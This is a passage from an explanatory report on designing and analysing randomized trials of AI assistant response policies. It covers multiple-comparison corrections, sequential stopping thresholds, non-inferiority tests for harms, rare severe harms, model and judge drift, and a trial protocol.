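If each of the six comparisons between the four policies has a 5% chance of producing a false finding, the chance of at least one could be as high as 30%. Testing each at 0.05/6, or 0.83%, keeps the overall chance below 5%. This stricter threshold raises the number of conversations needed to detect a difference of 0.10 between ask-then-hold and correct-then-soften from 1,140 to about 1,760.

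Researchers can also begin with a single test of whether all the policies have the same value. Wu and colleagues use a statistic that combines all the differences between policies and accounts for the conversations they share. For the 800 Great Wall conversations, the statistic is 24.2, well above the threshold of 7.8, so the policies differ in value. This test doesn't identify the best one.

Checking the results before the trial ends creates another chance of a false finding. Testing one comparison halfway through and again at the end raises a 5% error rate to about 8% if the researcher uses the ordinary threshold both times. Wu and colleagues calculate stricter thresholds for sequential trials. In a trial with eight policies and one check at the halfway point, the ordinary threshold would be 11.07. An O'Brien–Fleming rule stops the trial early only if the test statistic exceeds 15.94, and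 then uses 11.27 at the end. A Pocock rule uses 12.50 both times, which makes it easier than under O'Brien–Fleming to stop early but harder to find a difference at the end.

Early looks at the results may save little in a trial of assistants, because recruitment can finish before any delayed outcomes arrive. Luettgau and colleagues, for example, enrolled all participants between 3 and 10 July 2025 and began the follow-up on 17 July. Researchers have to recruit in batches to benefit from an early look at delayed outcomes.

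When early results change the probabilities of assignment, Yang and colleagues keep those probabilities away from 0 and 1 so that every policy still gets some users. They also weight each participant based on the probabilities that applied at the time.

### Showing that a policy is safe

A policy that improves quiz results might also upset people. A trial may be too small to detect that harm, so finding no significant difference in distress doesn't show that the policy is safe. Researchers can use a non-inferiority test to check whether the data rule out a harm larger than a margin they set in advance. For the weight-loss trial, Ghosh and colleagues chose a margin of 5.62 pounds, half the difference found between similar treatments in earlier research.

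Their formula for the number of participants replaces δ² with (margin − true difference)². Suppose 10% of users feel belittled whichever policy the assistant follows, and the developer wants to show that ask-then-hold raises this share by less than 3 percentage points compared with correct-then-soften. With a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the Great Wall design needs about 3,710 conversations, more than three times as many as the main comparison.

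A carelessly run trial can also make these tests easier to pass. If the model often fails to follow its instructions, the two policies become more alike and the new one looks safer than it is. This is another reason to check a sample of the model's replies.

Severe harms may be too rare to detect by comparing averages. If none occurs in 1,140 conversations, the data rule out only rates above about 1 in 380 (3/1,140). A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would be absent from 89% of trials of that size. A policy can even improve the average while seriously harming a few users, if many others gain a little.

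Luettgau and colleagues looked for such harms separately. A filter blocked potentially harmful replies and made the model write new ones. Without it, 22 people, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one such reply. The trial therefore tested GPT-4o with a filter rather than the model alone. The researchers also counted people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety became clearly worse or crossed a clinical threshold, about 6% to 8% in every condition. The hobby group had only about 250 people, so the trial could easily have missed a true difference of 3 percentage points.

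A researcher should define severe harms before the trial, have people read every conversation that may contain one, and set a rule for stopping the trial. These reviews can begin on the first day, because a dangerous reply is visible in the transcript long before the quiz. Finding very rare failures also requires tests that deliberately provoke them.

### Keeping the policy the same

All these calculations assume that the trial tests the same policies from beginning to end. Suppose the developer updates the model halfway through, and the value of ask-then-hold is 0.70 before the update and 0.62 after it. The trial's estimate is 0.66, which is the value of neither version. If the assignment odds stay the same, the update affects both arms equally in timing and the comparison is still fair, but it estimates the average advantage across the old model and its replacement.

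Memory shared between users causes a more serious problem, because an assistant that learns from each conversation follows a different policy with its hundredth user than with its first. If it learns in one arm which evidence persuades people and uses that evidence in the other arm, the arms become more alike. The framework of Fresh and Shin assumes there is no such interference between users.

The simplest solution is to freeze the model and switch off shared memory. If the developer wants to test an assistant that learns, each arm needs several copies, each with its own memory and its own group of users, and the copies are the independent units. A two-arm trial with one learning copy per arm has only two units, even if each copy talks with thousands of people. Ghosh and colleagues mention SMARTs that randomize groups, which would suit this case.

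The judge must stay the same too. If the provider updates it, the scores can change even if the assistant has not. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses how to tell a change in the system from a change in the judge. One simple check is to have the judge rescore the same set of old conversations every week.

### A protocol for the Great Wall trial

Fix before the first conversation:

- The main comparison is ask-then-hold against correct-then-soften. All other comparisons are exploratory.
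- The main outcome is a multiple-choice question about the Wall one week after the chat. Thumbs-up ratings are a secondary outcome and can't replace it.
- Each person has one conversation. The trial recruits 1,425 people, enough to detect a difference of 0.10 if 20% skip the quiz. If it must also show that ask-then-hold leaves fewer than 3 points more users feeling belittled, it recruits about 4,640.
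- The model, its instructions, the definition of pushback and the classifier that detects it stay frozen, and shared memory is off.
- There is no early look at quiz results. Two people read every flagged conversation within a day and can stop the trial.

Log for every user:

- the full text of the conversation, including hidden instructions and anything the assistant remembered
- the version of the model and of the classifier
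- each random assignment, the odds of each option and the time
- whether the assistant followed its instruction, in a sample of replies that people check
- when the user left the chat, and whether they took the quiz

Report:

- the number of users at each step, from recruitment to the quiz, for each opening and each response to pushback
- the value of all four policies and the difference in the main comparison, with 95% intervals
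- the same difference if every missing user of one policy had failed and every missing user of the other had passed, and the reverse
- every severe harm, with the policy the assistant was following
- any departure from the plan, including model updates
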